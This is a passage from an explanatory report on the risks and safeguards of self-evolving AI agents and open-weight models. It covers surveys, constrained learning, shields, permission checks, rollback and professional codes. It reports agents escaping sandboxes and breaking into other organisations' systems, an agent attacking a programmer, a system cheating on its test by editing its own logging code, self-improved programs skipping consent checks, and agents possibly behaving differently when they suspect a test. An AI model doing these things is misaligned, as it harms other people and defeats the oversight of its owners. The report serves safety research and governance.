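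Readers can just as easily infer too much from a field that is filled in. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the most forthcoming developers in the index, yet agents from both broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Those agents were running in internal tests, which the index leaves out because it covers only products that the public can use. It also leaves out small projects such as MJ Rathbun. The recent cases of agents exceeding their limits all came from internal tests or small projects.

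### What the code of open projects contains

For open projects, researchers can read the code instead of relying on the developer's description. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) did this for 157 agent projects on GitHub in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. Each project had at least 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity.

Most of these developers had set some limits. At least 143 projects (91%) had some control that required approval or authorisation, and at least 107 (68%) had some form of sandboxing. Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 projects, and tests related to security or safety in 95. But only eight projects (5%) had tests in which somebody tries to manipulate the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page.

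Controls often covered one route to an action and missed another. An agent might need permission to run a command while its user is at the keyboard, but not when the same command comes from an automatic mode or a plug-in. Dai and colleagues found 123 projects where a change of mode might open an uncontrolled route, which they describe as places to check rather than confirmed faults. A spending cap at the refund desk would have the same weakness if it applied to the chat window but not to email.

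The 68% figure for sandboxing is also generous, because the researchers counted a safeguard as present without testing whether it works. The study provides even less evidence about drift. In 128 projects, an action taken during a task could reach saved settings or other stored state, so a change might outlast the task. But none of the study's four test categories is specific to comparing an agent before and after it has learned. The sample would also have excluded the nephew's afternoon project, because it had no stars.

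### What engineers report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems already in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the order of work in advance. Some let the agent read company systems but not change them, or had it propose actions for an engineer to carry out. The one team that allowed unrestricted exploration confined it to a sandbox.

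This survey is the best evidence that market pressure can favour limits. The teams had knowingly accepted less capable agents in return for control, because an unreliable agent is hard to sell or use. In the race models, by contrast, a careful team loses to a faster rival. More than a third of the practitioners named reliability and other technical performance as their top priority, while 3% named governance.

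The interviewed teams, however, put quality and correctness ahead of security, and got much of their security as a by-product of restricting the agent. Limits chosen for reliability work well against faults that annoy customers, but they give less protection against agent behavior that customers like, such as issuing refunds they never asked for.

Testing was less thorough than supervision. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work. Human checkers can catch a bad answer, but without a benchmark a team will struggle to notice when an agent gets slightly worse from one month to the next.

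The field as a whole is probably less careful than these figures suggest. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and firms that agree to an interview may be more careful than firms that refuse. The results also mostly describe agents with stable models. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model exactly as its developer supplied it, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The survey is also a year old, and practice may have changed.

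### Altered models in circulation

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the parameters can try to undo that training. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models with their safeguards removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Uploads of original models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software that automates the removal of safeguards appeared in late 2025.

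Deleting the original achieves little when so many copies exist. Three accounts made about half of the copies. One of them, with 936, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but they report that models it distributed are still in circulation. Because so few accounts make so many of the copies, platforms could affect far more copies by removing a few large distributors than by removing any of the thousand or so people who alter the models.

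The totals are rough. They count repositories, which are online folders, so two entries may contain the same model. GPT-5 sorted the entries, and nobody measured how often it was wrong. Garcia and colleagues also cite two earlier counts, of 8,608 and about 11,000 altered models, made with other methods. The models in the first count complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so even a model advertised as having no safeguards may refuse some.

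The number of altered models is also weak evidence of how much harm they cause. The researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models. They classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware, and the rest as ambiguous. They did not measure how many people used the malicious applications or whether they harmed anyone.

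Removing a model's refusals is a deliberate change, so it is not uncontrolled development in itself. But it does remove a limit, so a self-evolving agent built on such a model has little caution even before it begins to evolve.

### A release that nobody can take back

The strongest objection to open weights is that a developer cannot undo a mistake after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because the copies are on other people's computers.

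The developer of an open model can't see who uses it or cut off a user who abuses it. If the developer supplies a separate filter for harmful requests, the user can switch it off. Further training can remove the model's own refusals, and Casper and colleagues say that enough of it can undo any model's safeguards. Altered open image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

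Good intentions don't solve the problem, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show with a simple model. Suppose several groups could each release something, and each will do so only if it expects more good than harm. The release has a true value V*, and each group estimates that value with a random error. If V* is negative, everyone should hold back, but a group whose error is large enough will think the release is a good idea. If each of N groups has a probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one of them does is

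P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With 20 groups and a 5% chance each, P is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Unlike in the races, nobody in this model is selfish or in a hurry. The most optimistic group decides for all the others. The paper gives the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia who imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done so before him, but their restraint did not prevent the rabbit plague that followed.

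Like the calculation for an agent's repeated updates, this one assumes independent errors. But developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors probably overlap. The true chance that at least one of 20 such groups errs is probably between 5%, if they all erred together, and 64%, if their errors were independent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, take a vote, or demand a larger expected benefit when many others could also act. In the paper's main example, where the errors in each group's estimate are about as large as the harm itself, a single group releases wrongly 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five groups does so is 58%. A majority vote among the five would reduce this to about 3%. Even without a vote, a developer can learn from seeing that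 others have held back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later forum post, explores how the problem shrinks when people account for such signals.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to give many people a veto. If 20 officials each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful model, and any one of them can block it, the model has a 64% chance of being blocked. Acting alone also seems to have been right in some historical cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independence so strongly that encouraging it somewhat could have helped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum essay, says that people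 tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

The argument applies best to the first release of a dangerous ability, because once one capable model is public, a second of the same kind adds much less danger. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond closed ones. Withholding a model may only delay the danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. Still, a delay of that length could be valuable for safeguards that take a few months to build.

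### What openness makes possible

Much of the evidence about drift, including the self-training results from Shao and colleagues, exists because developers published their models. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most advanced of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that closed developers benefit too, since they often adopt techniques and safety practices that others developed on open models.

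Outsiders can also fix flaws in an open system, although fixes spread less reliably than flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in an open agent can publish a fix the same day, but each owner has to install it. A company that runs a closed agent on its own servers can fix it for all its customers at once.

Central control has its own dangers. Almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues warn that one company's outage, price rise or loss of safety could affect many products at once. They add that having only a few models makes evaluation easier. OpenAI could withdraw the bad GPT-4o update quickly because it controlled the model, but the same control had allowed it to change the model for its users in the first place.

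Someone who runs an open-weight model decides when it changes. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades had broken their agents. With a closed model, a team can do this only as long as the supplier offers the old version. A downloaded model that stays the same is an advantage for teams that worry mainly about unreviewed change, provided that somebody also monitors the agent's memory and tools.

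### Open and closed developers compared

Open developers disclose more on average, but their scores vary widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The five with open flagship models averaged about 50, and the other eight about 35. IBM scored 95, and without it the open average falls to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. A company can evidently publish a model's parameters without explaining much about how it made them. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that clearly describes a dangerous practice could still score well.

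Open developers report little about the safeguards that matter most once a model is public. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included a test of deliberately retraining the model to be harmful, and none mentioned training to resist such tampering. As with the AI Agent Index, "no mention" doesn't mean the developer did nothing. These results can't be compared with closed models, because outsiders don't have a closed model's parameters to tamper with.

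Developers have published the program around the model for seven of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, and the other 23 agents are fully closed. Two of the seven open agents and two of the 23 closed ones lack a documented way to stop them. With numbers this small, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. The labels are also misleading, because OpenAI's Codex counts as open in this sense even though the models it normally runs on are closed.

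Dai and colleagues found sandboxing in 68% of the open projects they studied, while Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index documents it for 30% of its agents. These figures do not show that open projects are safer, because the first study looked for sandboxing in code and the second looked for public statements about it. Many of the open projects are also coding agents, which particularly need a sandbox because they run commands. A fair test would apply one method to both groups, which would require closed developers to let somebody inspect their code.

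None of these surveys compares open and closed agents on how often they drift, how often they harm someone, or how many have an update check or a rollback. Calculating a rate of harm would also require a count of the agents in use. Companies with closed agents could count theirs but seldom publish the figures, and nobody has a complete count of open agents because anyone can copy them.

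## Technical safeguards and how they perform in tests

An owner learns little from the number of safeguards on a learning system without some idea of how well they work. Several safeguards can apply to a change in the system before it affects anyone. Designers can limit what the system learns, block some of its actions, keep some of its parts from changing and confine it to a closed environment. They can then test each new version and ask a person to approve it. If the new version still goes wrong, the owner can return to an earlier one or pause the system.

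### A budget for harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, anything that raises the score is worth doing. Constrained reinforcement learning also counts costs and sets a ceiling on them. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, give the most common form:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost at that step, and d is the bound. E means the average over all possible outcomes, and γ (gamma), a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. For the refund agent, the reward could be the customer's rating, and the cost could be the amount, in pounds, that it pays to people who aren't owed a refund.

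A popular training method subtracts λ (lambda) times the cost from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the average is below, so developers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

The bound limits only the average cost, so it can allow a large loss on a single day. If d is £50 a day and we ignore γ, an agent that behaves perfectly for 99 days and gives away £4,000 on the hundredth satisfies the constraint, because its average cost is £40 a day. Someone also has to define the cost, and if the definition leaves out vouchers, the constraint won't limit them, just as a spending cap with the same omission wouldn't.

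Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods that take costs into account on eight simulated robot tasks, such as steering round hazards or walking under a low ceiling. Each task had three levels of difficulty, making 24 cases. No method was best in every case. The one with the adjustable λ kept its average cost within the bound in 23 cases, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. Another method did so in eight cases, more than any other, but stayed within the bound in only 17. Learning from camera images made both safety and reward worse.

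These results describe the systems after 500 million training steps. A robot can break the rule many times during training, which matters little in a simulator but is a serious problem when an agent learns from real customers in a shop.

Building the limit into training has an advantage over adding it later. *MC-CPO* (2026) tested a simulated tutoring system rewarded for keeping students engaged. Without a constraint, the system learned to exploit a loophole almost every time and received a reward of 0.999 out of a possible 1. With a constraint during training, it nearly stopped exploiting the loophole, and its reward settled at 0.600, about what theory predicts for a tutor that does not exploit it. The constraint therefore sacrificed little legitimate reward. A filter applied only after training did not change what the system had learned, so the underlying system still favored the loophole.

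### Limits that a system forgets

Most constrained methods assume that the environment stays the same. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested what happens when it changes. In one test, a simulated robot had to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps it lost a leg or got one back. In another, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

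The safety rule stayed the same throughout each test, but violations rose when the task changed. CPO, an established safe-learning method, tipped the mug much more often when the task switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. It had learned to follow the rule in particular circumstances and lost some of that ability when they changed.

One remedy for forgetting is to make important parameters hard to change. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to training:

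penalty = k × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is a parameter's value after an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how much it mattered there, and k sets the overall strength. Coursey and colleagues tried this alone and in two new versions. One gives more protection to parameters associated with low-cost behaviour. The other also subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

| Method | Running robot: cost | Robot arm: cost | Robot arm: tasks completed |
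|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 7,368 | 112,210 | 89% |
| Protect important parameters | 6,423 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Protect "safe" parameters more | 6,294 | 126,259 | 79% |
| Protect parameters and penalise cost | 393 | 25,014 | 14% |
| CPO | 496 | 68,818 | 85% |

Protecting the "safe" parameters hardly helped. Penalising unsafe behaviour worked well for the running robot, but it made the robot arm so cautious that it seldom finished a task. The figures are averages over five runs that varied widely, particularly for the arm, so small differences are not meaningful. The methods also received a signal whenever the task changed, which may not happen in real use. A shop, for example, may not notice that its customers have changed until it starts losing money.

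### Shields

A limit enforced outside the learner can't be forgotten in this way. A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or alters the unsafe ones. The fifty-pound cap on the refund desk is a simple example. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the shield replaces an action, the system should learn from the action taken and not only from the one it proposed.

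Shields can prevent harm during training as well as afterwards. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software agents learned to cross a slippery grid containing lava. Those with a shield fell in only a few times and reached a high reward early. An agent without one also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so judging it by reward alone would have hidden the falls.

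Robots in cluttered rooms are harder to protect. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, built a shield for a robot arm that follows spoken-style instructions, such as fetching a dish. The shield treats the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and encloses the hazard, perhaps a glass, in another. Let h be roughly the gap between part of the arm and the hazard, and ḣ the rate at which the gap changes. Whenever the robot's policy commands a movement, the shield calculates the nearest movement that satisfies

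ḣ ≥ −αh

for all five parts. With α = 10, the value in the tests, and measurements in metres and seconds, the arm may close a 10-centimetre gap at up to one metre per second, but a one-centimetre gap at only 10 centimetres per second. It slows down as it gets closer and in theory never touches the glass.

In simulations with six patterns of hazard movement, including one where the hazard stayed still, the shield reduced collisions from 65.62% of attempts to 27.27%. The share of attempts in which the arm finished its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. On a physical arm, collisions fell from 11 of 16 attempts to 3 of 16.

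That is a large improvement, but the shield still allows a collision in one of every four attempts, which falls well short of the theory. The proof assumes a stationary hazard and exact knowledge of every position and shape. The real system estimates the hazard's shape once, from camera images, and then tracks only its centre. The shield does not cover the elbow and upper arm. It also relies on a vision-language model to identify the hazard at the start, so it does not protect against anything the model fails to identify. If no movement satisfies all five conditions, the robot carries out the original, unfiltered command. Stopping instead would not guarantee safety, because a stationary arm can still be in the way of a moving object.

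*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach for a four-legged robot, a filter that simulates the next five footsteps and searches for safer ones only if it predicts a collision. In simulation, the robot still touched obstacles for about 30 time steps per run, fewer than with two older kinds of filter. The filter needs a map of every obstacle beforehand, and the robot's feet don't always land where planned.

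Nearly all shields depend on such a model of the world. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a shield designed for the worst case can be too cautious to be useful, and a shield's behaviour may be undefined when reality differs from the model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports work on shields that learn their model from data while the policy trains. This reduces the need for a perfect model, but it makes the shield another learning system that somebody has to check.

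*CBF-RL* (2025) raises a different concern, that a robot may never learn a limit that a filter always enforces for it, so the filter has to stay on permanently. The paper proposes using the filter during training and also rewarding safe movement. A humanoid robot trained this way could climb stairs without the filter. This is attractive for a robot that has finished learning, but an agent that continues to learn could unlearn the limit, as the coffee-mug test suggests, so its owner would do better to keep the filter as well.

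### Fixed parts and closed environments

A designer can also decide which parts of an agent may change, and when. Gao and colleagues distinguish changes made during a task from changes made between tasks. Allowing changes only between tasks gives the owner time to test a new version before a customer uses it. Regulators use a similar idea when they approve a plan of permitted changes in advance.

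Keeping part of an agent fixed helps only if safety depends on that part. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent whose model was fixed, and it still became less safe through its memory alone. The parts most worth keeping fixed are probably those that restrain the agent or record what it does, such as the spending cap, the permission check and the complaints log. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine was able to cheat on its test only because it could edit its own logging code.

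A sandbox is secure only if its designers know every way out. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service for software packages, and at Anthropic the internet connection was open. A more reliable design gives a program access to only a short list of functions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, used such a design in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Each program ran in a separate process with time limits, and the environment recorded every protected action, so a program couldn't conceal an action by leaving it out of its own report.

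### The permission that went out of date

The experiment in that sandbox examined the checks a new version has to pass. A fixed language model, the editor, repeatedly rewrote a small program to make it use fewer resources. The instructions always required the program to follow all the permission rules.

The first program requested permission from an authority before every protected action. In the main version of the task, the permission request took 12 units and the action took one. The editor changed the program to store the answer and ask again only if the version number on the permission changed. Looking up that number took one unit, so a repeated request now used 2 units instead of 13. The new program passed every test because, under the existing rules, the version number changed whenever the permission did.

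The researchers then changed the rules so that, in one task, a permission could depend on another permission further up a chain. Withdrawing the upper permission made the lower one invalid but left its version number unchanged. Similarly, an agent at the refund desk might store a manager's approval and check only whether the manager had cancelled it. If head office withdrew the manager's authority to approve refunds, the agent would keep paying them.

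The researchers revealed the new rule and added tests for it at the same time, so the fault was easy to detect. The problem was in choosing which program to run. Systems of this kind keep an archive of past programs with their scores, and the stored scores dated from before the change. In one recorded history, a program from round 3 still ranked first because it had used few resources and passed the old tests, although it scored zero on the new ones. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were in the archive, but the system kept choosing the one from round 3 until the experiment ended at round 100.

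This happened in 22 of 48 histories, and every one of those archives contained a correct program. The histories ran on parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The functions that the researchers took from the latter had no step for updating old scores when the tests change. In a comparison with equal numbers of edits, the researchers updated the scores in one branch of each history and left them alone in the other:

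| Scores used after the change | Unsafe, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

"Unsafe" means that the program did something without permission. "Fully correct" means that it did everything it was allowed to do and nothing else, so a program can't succeed by refusing all requests.

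The independent tests combined events in ways the main tests did not. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After the permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, so the program treated its old answer for request B as current. A test that never alternated between A and B would miss this.

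Refreshing a score takes little work compared with inventing a repair, and in the recorded history it replaced the unsafe program before the editor had written any new code. But the owner has to refresh the score of the program that will run. In a related set of 72 histories, rechecking only the program that the editor would work on next left the number of unsafe programs in use at the end unchanged at 22, while rechecking the program that would run reduced it to zero.

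The researchers chose a rule change that would break this particular shortcut, so 22 of 48 is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice. The rate also depended on which model did the editing. All 22 failures came from the 24 histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test with Casbin, a real program for managing permissions, the failures came from Sonnet's histories instead.

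### Approval by a person

An owner can also require a person to approve each new version or each important action. Approving versions would have been difficult here, because the code with the stored permission was a sensible optimization that passed every test. A reviewer could have spotted the flaw only by anticipating a rule that didn't exist yet.

Requiring approval for actions has a different weakness. Asking takes time, so an agent under pressure to save time will ask less. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user whose consent cost 12 units to obtain. In 72 runs, three editors worked on efficiency, always starting from the current program, and the early tests covered only the basic cases. After three rounds, the programs cost about 71% less to run, but only 15% of them still respected the user's consent. Full tests began in the fourth round, but 48 of the 72 runs ended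 with an unsafe program.

In one example, the program used fewer units because it asked for consent only once. The user agreed to publication and the program published twice, then the user withdrew consent and the program published twice more. A repaired version asked before each of the four requests and refused the last two. It used 50 units instead of 16, and the extra 34 were needed to detect that the user had withdrawn consent.

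The three editors in those runs were weaker models than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later set of 66 runs on consent and similar approval tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol never left an unsafe program in use. But although it reliably followed the rules it could see, it also produced most of the shortcuts that failed when a rule changed. Better editors solve only part of the problem because they can't test for a rule they haven't been told about.

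A guard that checks consent at the moment of action is more dependable. It blocked every unauthorised action in the final programs of 288 runs. However, 35 of those programs failed to do some of the work they were allowed to do, because blocking an action doesn't fix the program that attempted it.

Conversational agents can lose track of a withdrawn approval even without self-improvement. The researchers took airline and retail service conversations in which the customer withdrew permission, and asked the agent for its next action. The agent never proposed an unauthorised change immediately after the withdrawal. It did so in 42 of 224 cases after four exchanges of neutral conversation, and in 21 after twelve. Six rounds of self-improvement barely changed these counts (to 40 and 17), so the problem is a weakness of the agents rather than a result of drift.

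All these users were simulated, and a real person might approve requests without reading them. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, usually told it not to ask.

### Rollback and pausing

Many systems keep the current program whenever no new one passes the tests. This rule is sensible as long as the current program works, but if that program has just failed too, rejecting the new ones leaves a bad program in place.

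Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of this decision. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair, with two attempts at each. Both attempts failed the tests in 14 cases, six with GPT and eight with Sonnet. Returning to the first program, which was correct, restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the current program restored it in none. The tests, faulty programs and attempted repairs were the same under both rules, so only the choice of what to run next can explain the difference.

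The usual rollback is to the last version that passed its tests, but that version may be unsafe if the rules have since changed. After one change to the permission rules, the researchers examined 72 program histories, taking from each the most recent version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. The first programs were all still correct, because they had never stored a permission. An owner should therefore test an old version against the current rules before returning to it.

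In another test, a new rule required a receipt, and every earlier program failed, including the first. The only safe choice was to pause until the editor produced a program that passed. This took one round of repair in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other. During that extra round, a system that kept its current program would have run an unsafe one, while a paused system would have done no work.

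A refund desk can close for an hour while somebody repairs its agent. But a robot holding a heavy load can't safely switch itself off, so its designer needs to prepare a safe way to stop. Rollbacks and pauses can't recover money the agent has already paid out or retract a message it has already published, so both work best when somebody notices the failure quickly.

The editor can repair one version of a program while another version runs. With the three weaker editors, six rounds of work on the faulty program left 14 of 42 cases unsafe, while starting again from the first program left one. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly every case with either method. A repair may not last. In one history, a program was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93. New code caused the later failure, so testing has to continue after a fault appears to be fixed.

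### Hazards without a test

All these safeguards require someone to describe the danger first. Constrained learning needs a cost function, a shield needs a description of what to avoid, and an update check needs a test that the bad version will fail. In the permission experiment, the researchers knew the new rule and immediately supplied correct tests for it. Outside a laboratory, the rule may change months before anyone adds a test, and until then refreshed scores would be no more useful than old ones.

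An owner can partly prepare for this by recording which conditions each test result depends on. If a program passed under last year's refund policy, for example, the owner knows to test it again when the policy changes. These records prevent an outdated pass from being treated as current, though they don't reveal unknown hazards.

Independent tests also help, especially if the system never learns from them. Zhang and colleagues kept their hidden tests out of both the editor's feedback and the choice of programs. This stops a system from fitting itself to the answers, but not from recognising that it is being tested. The short programs in this experiment had little chance to recognise a test. An agent built on a language model can read its surroundings, and might easily notice that a hundred refund customers with similar names are invented. If the agent behaves better whenever it suspects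 a test, it can pass every update check and still misbehave with real customers.

None of these experiments measured how often that happens. In the Anthropic cases, Claude made the opposite mistake and attacked real systems while treating them as a simulation. Limits on real actions have an advantage here. The spending cap works equally well whether or not the agent thinks somebody is watching, and records of real payments can reveal a difference that the tests missed.

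### Who can afford the checks

Safeguards reduced efficiency gains less than one might expect in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who followed 288 runs under each of several policies and compared the final programs with the first ones. With full tests from the start, all 288 final programs were correct and used 43.4% fewer resources on average. Testing old versions before a rollback gave almost the same result, with a reduction of 43.5%. When the editor worked purely on efficiency and the full tests began late, the reduction reached 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 programs were correct. Part of the extra reduction came from skipping checks that the programs needed.

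These figures leave out the cost of testing. If C₀ is the cost of one batch of work with the first program, C the cost with the improved one, V the cost of testing a version, and B the number of batches each version handles, then

total cost compared with the first program = (B × C + V) / (B × C₀)

With one batch per version, testing used more resources than the improvements saved. With 100 batches, full testing left a net saving of about 37%, and with 10,000, about 40%. These figures exclude the resources needed to run the editor, which could be considerable.

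The formula favours large companies, because a test costs the same whether the new version serves thirty customers or three million. If the shop tests its agent every week with a hundred invented customers but has only thirty real ones, it spends most of its budget on testing. Updating the agent once a month instead would cut the cost of testing to about a quarter and reduce the number of changes that could go wrong.

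Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for research on simulated robots. Tomilin and colleagues completed their whole comparison in two weeks on a single powerful graphics processor, and estimate that the most widely used earlier benchmark would have taken close to a year. Some of the time saved is needed for repeated training runs. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs per method, and about 22% with five. If a small group trains a system only once, a good result may be due to chance.

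The largest expense for such a group is probably writing good tests, which none of these calculations include. Zhang and colleagues started with a correct program, a complete statement of the rules, and tests they assumed to be right. The group would have to produce all three or get them from someone else. Published tests would save a lot of work, but a language model may already have seen them in training, so the group would still need some private tests based on its own customers.

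## Voluntary norms and developers' own commitments

The nephew can skip all of these tests. If no law or contract requires them, only a norm could make him run them, either his profession's code or a promise of his own. Roboticists began writing such codes about twenty years ago. The leading AI companies have published their own promises since 2023, and in 2026 their models began to reach the abilities those promises covered.

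### Codes for people who build robots

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap of 2006, which Veruggio coordinated, lists thirteen principles for designers, makers and users of robots, including informed consent and responsibility for the biosphere. It also quotes the rule from engineering codes that engineers should work only in areas of their competence. The roadmap states that its contributors had no authority to issue a declaration of principles, so it is not binding and nobody checks compliance. It adds that a future code would need conditions such as periodic review and help from ethics committees.

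In 2010, a workshop organised by two British research councils drew up five Principles of Robotics for designers, builders and users, with no inspector or penalties to enforce them. One principle is that robots are products, and that people should design them using processes that assure safety and security. Another is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, and the commentary suggests a register like the one for cars. With a similar register for online agents, Scott Shambaugh would have been able to find out whom to contact about the agent MJ Rathbun.

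In February 2017, the European Parliament proposed a code for robotics engineers as an annex to a resolution on civil law. The code was also voluntary, but under it researchers would need approval from a research ethics committee before testing a robot on people or in a real environment. It also asked for reversibility, meaning that a robot should be programmed to identify which of its actions it can undo, and how. This helps less with a machine that learns. If an AI agent issues a mistaken refund, for example, the company can take back the money while the agent keeps the note that led it to make the payment. The Parliament could only recommend the code to the European Commission, which instead appointed an expert group that published broader guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2019.

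The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, addressed learning systems directly in its 2018 code of ethics. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. The rule is demanding, and few owners of self-evolving agents could show that they follow it. The society can expel a member who breaks the code, but programmers don't need to be members to work.

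The *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by a group of academics, treats updates as a separate phase of responsibility. Like the older roadmap, it can't bind anyone, but the idea is useful because the person who changes a system is often not the person who designed it. If the nephew builds the refund agent and the shop later switches on its memory, the shop should be responsible for that decision. The idea is harder to apply when the agent updates itself after every customer. No person decides on any single update, so somebody would have to be responsible for letting the updates run.

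### Robots that reproduce, and laws for agents

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considers the more extreme case, in which nobody designs the finished machine. Each robot has a digital specification, comparable to DNA. A program mixes the specifications of two successful robots or randomly changes one, and an automated workshop builds the offspring. People design only the process, an approach the paper calls "second order engineering". The robots might multiply until they use up space or energy, or become good at their task in harmful ways, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber.

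The main proposal is to allow reproduction only in a central facility. If ten robots could double their number every week by themselves, there would be 10,240 after ten weeks. A facility that builds at most five a day would add only 350 in the same time. Its staff could also test each new robot before releasing it, or inspect a specification and destroy it before building anything. If something went wrong, they could stop all reproduction with a kill switch.

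Eiben and colleagues also suggest using computer models to predict how the robots will evolve, and building values into the robots, such as not wanting to reproduce outside the facility. They acknowledge that detailed prediction is not currently possible, though rough forecasts can still be useful, as they are for weather and epidemics. They also warn that built-in values can disappear through mutation, so staff would have to check for them in every generation. Robots might evolve to stop reporting their data, which is a reason to give each one a recorder like an aircraft's. People may also grow fond of a robot with big eyes and refuse to switch it off.

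These duties fall on whoever runs the system. At least one person should understand how the process works and why it matters morally, and people should be able to monitor it. Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough for this. They propose no outside inspector, and a second group could build a facility without a kill switch. The proposal is harder to carry out for software, because an agent can be copied without a workshop. The nearest equivalent is probably to route every update through one server that the agent can't edit.

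Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, proposed three laws modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In strict order of priority, an agent must stay safe and stable through any modification, preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks, and be able to improve its own parts as tasks and circumstances change.

The order of the laws is sensible. Removing the refund habit would lower the agent's ratings, which the first law would permit even though the second alone might not. But the laws bind the agents, which can't be held responsible, and leave out the owner. They also don't specify how to establish that a modification is safe, which is the hard part because no general procedure can certify every future version in advance. The laws are reasonable design goals, but to work as norms they would need to make a named person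 responsible for running an update check and keeping the results.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who isn't sure whether a model is dangerous can release it in stages. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. In February 2019 it published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse, and followed it with larger ones. It published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had released a replica of about the same size.

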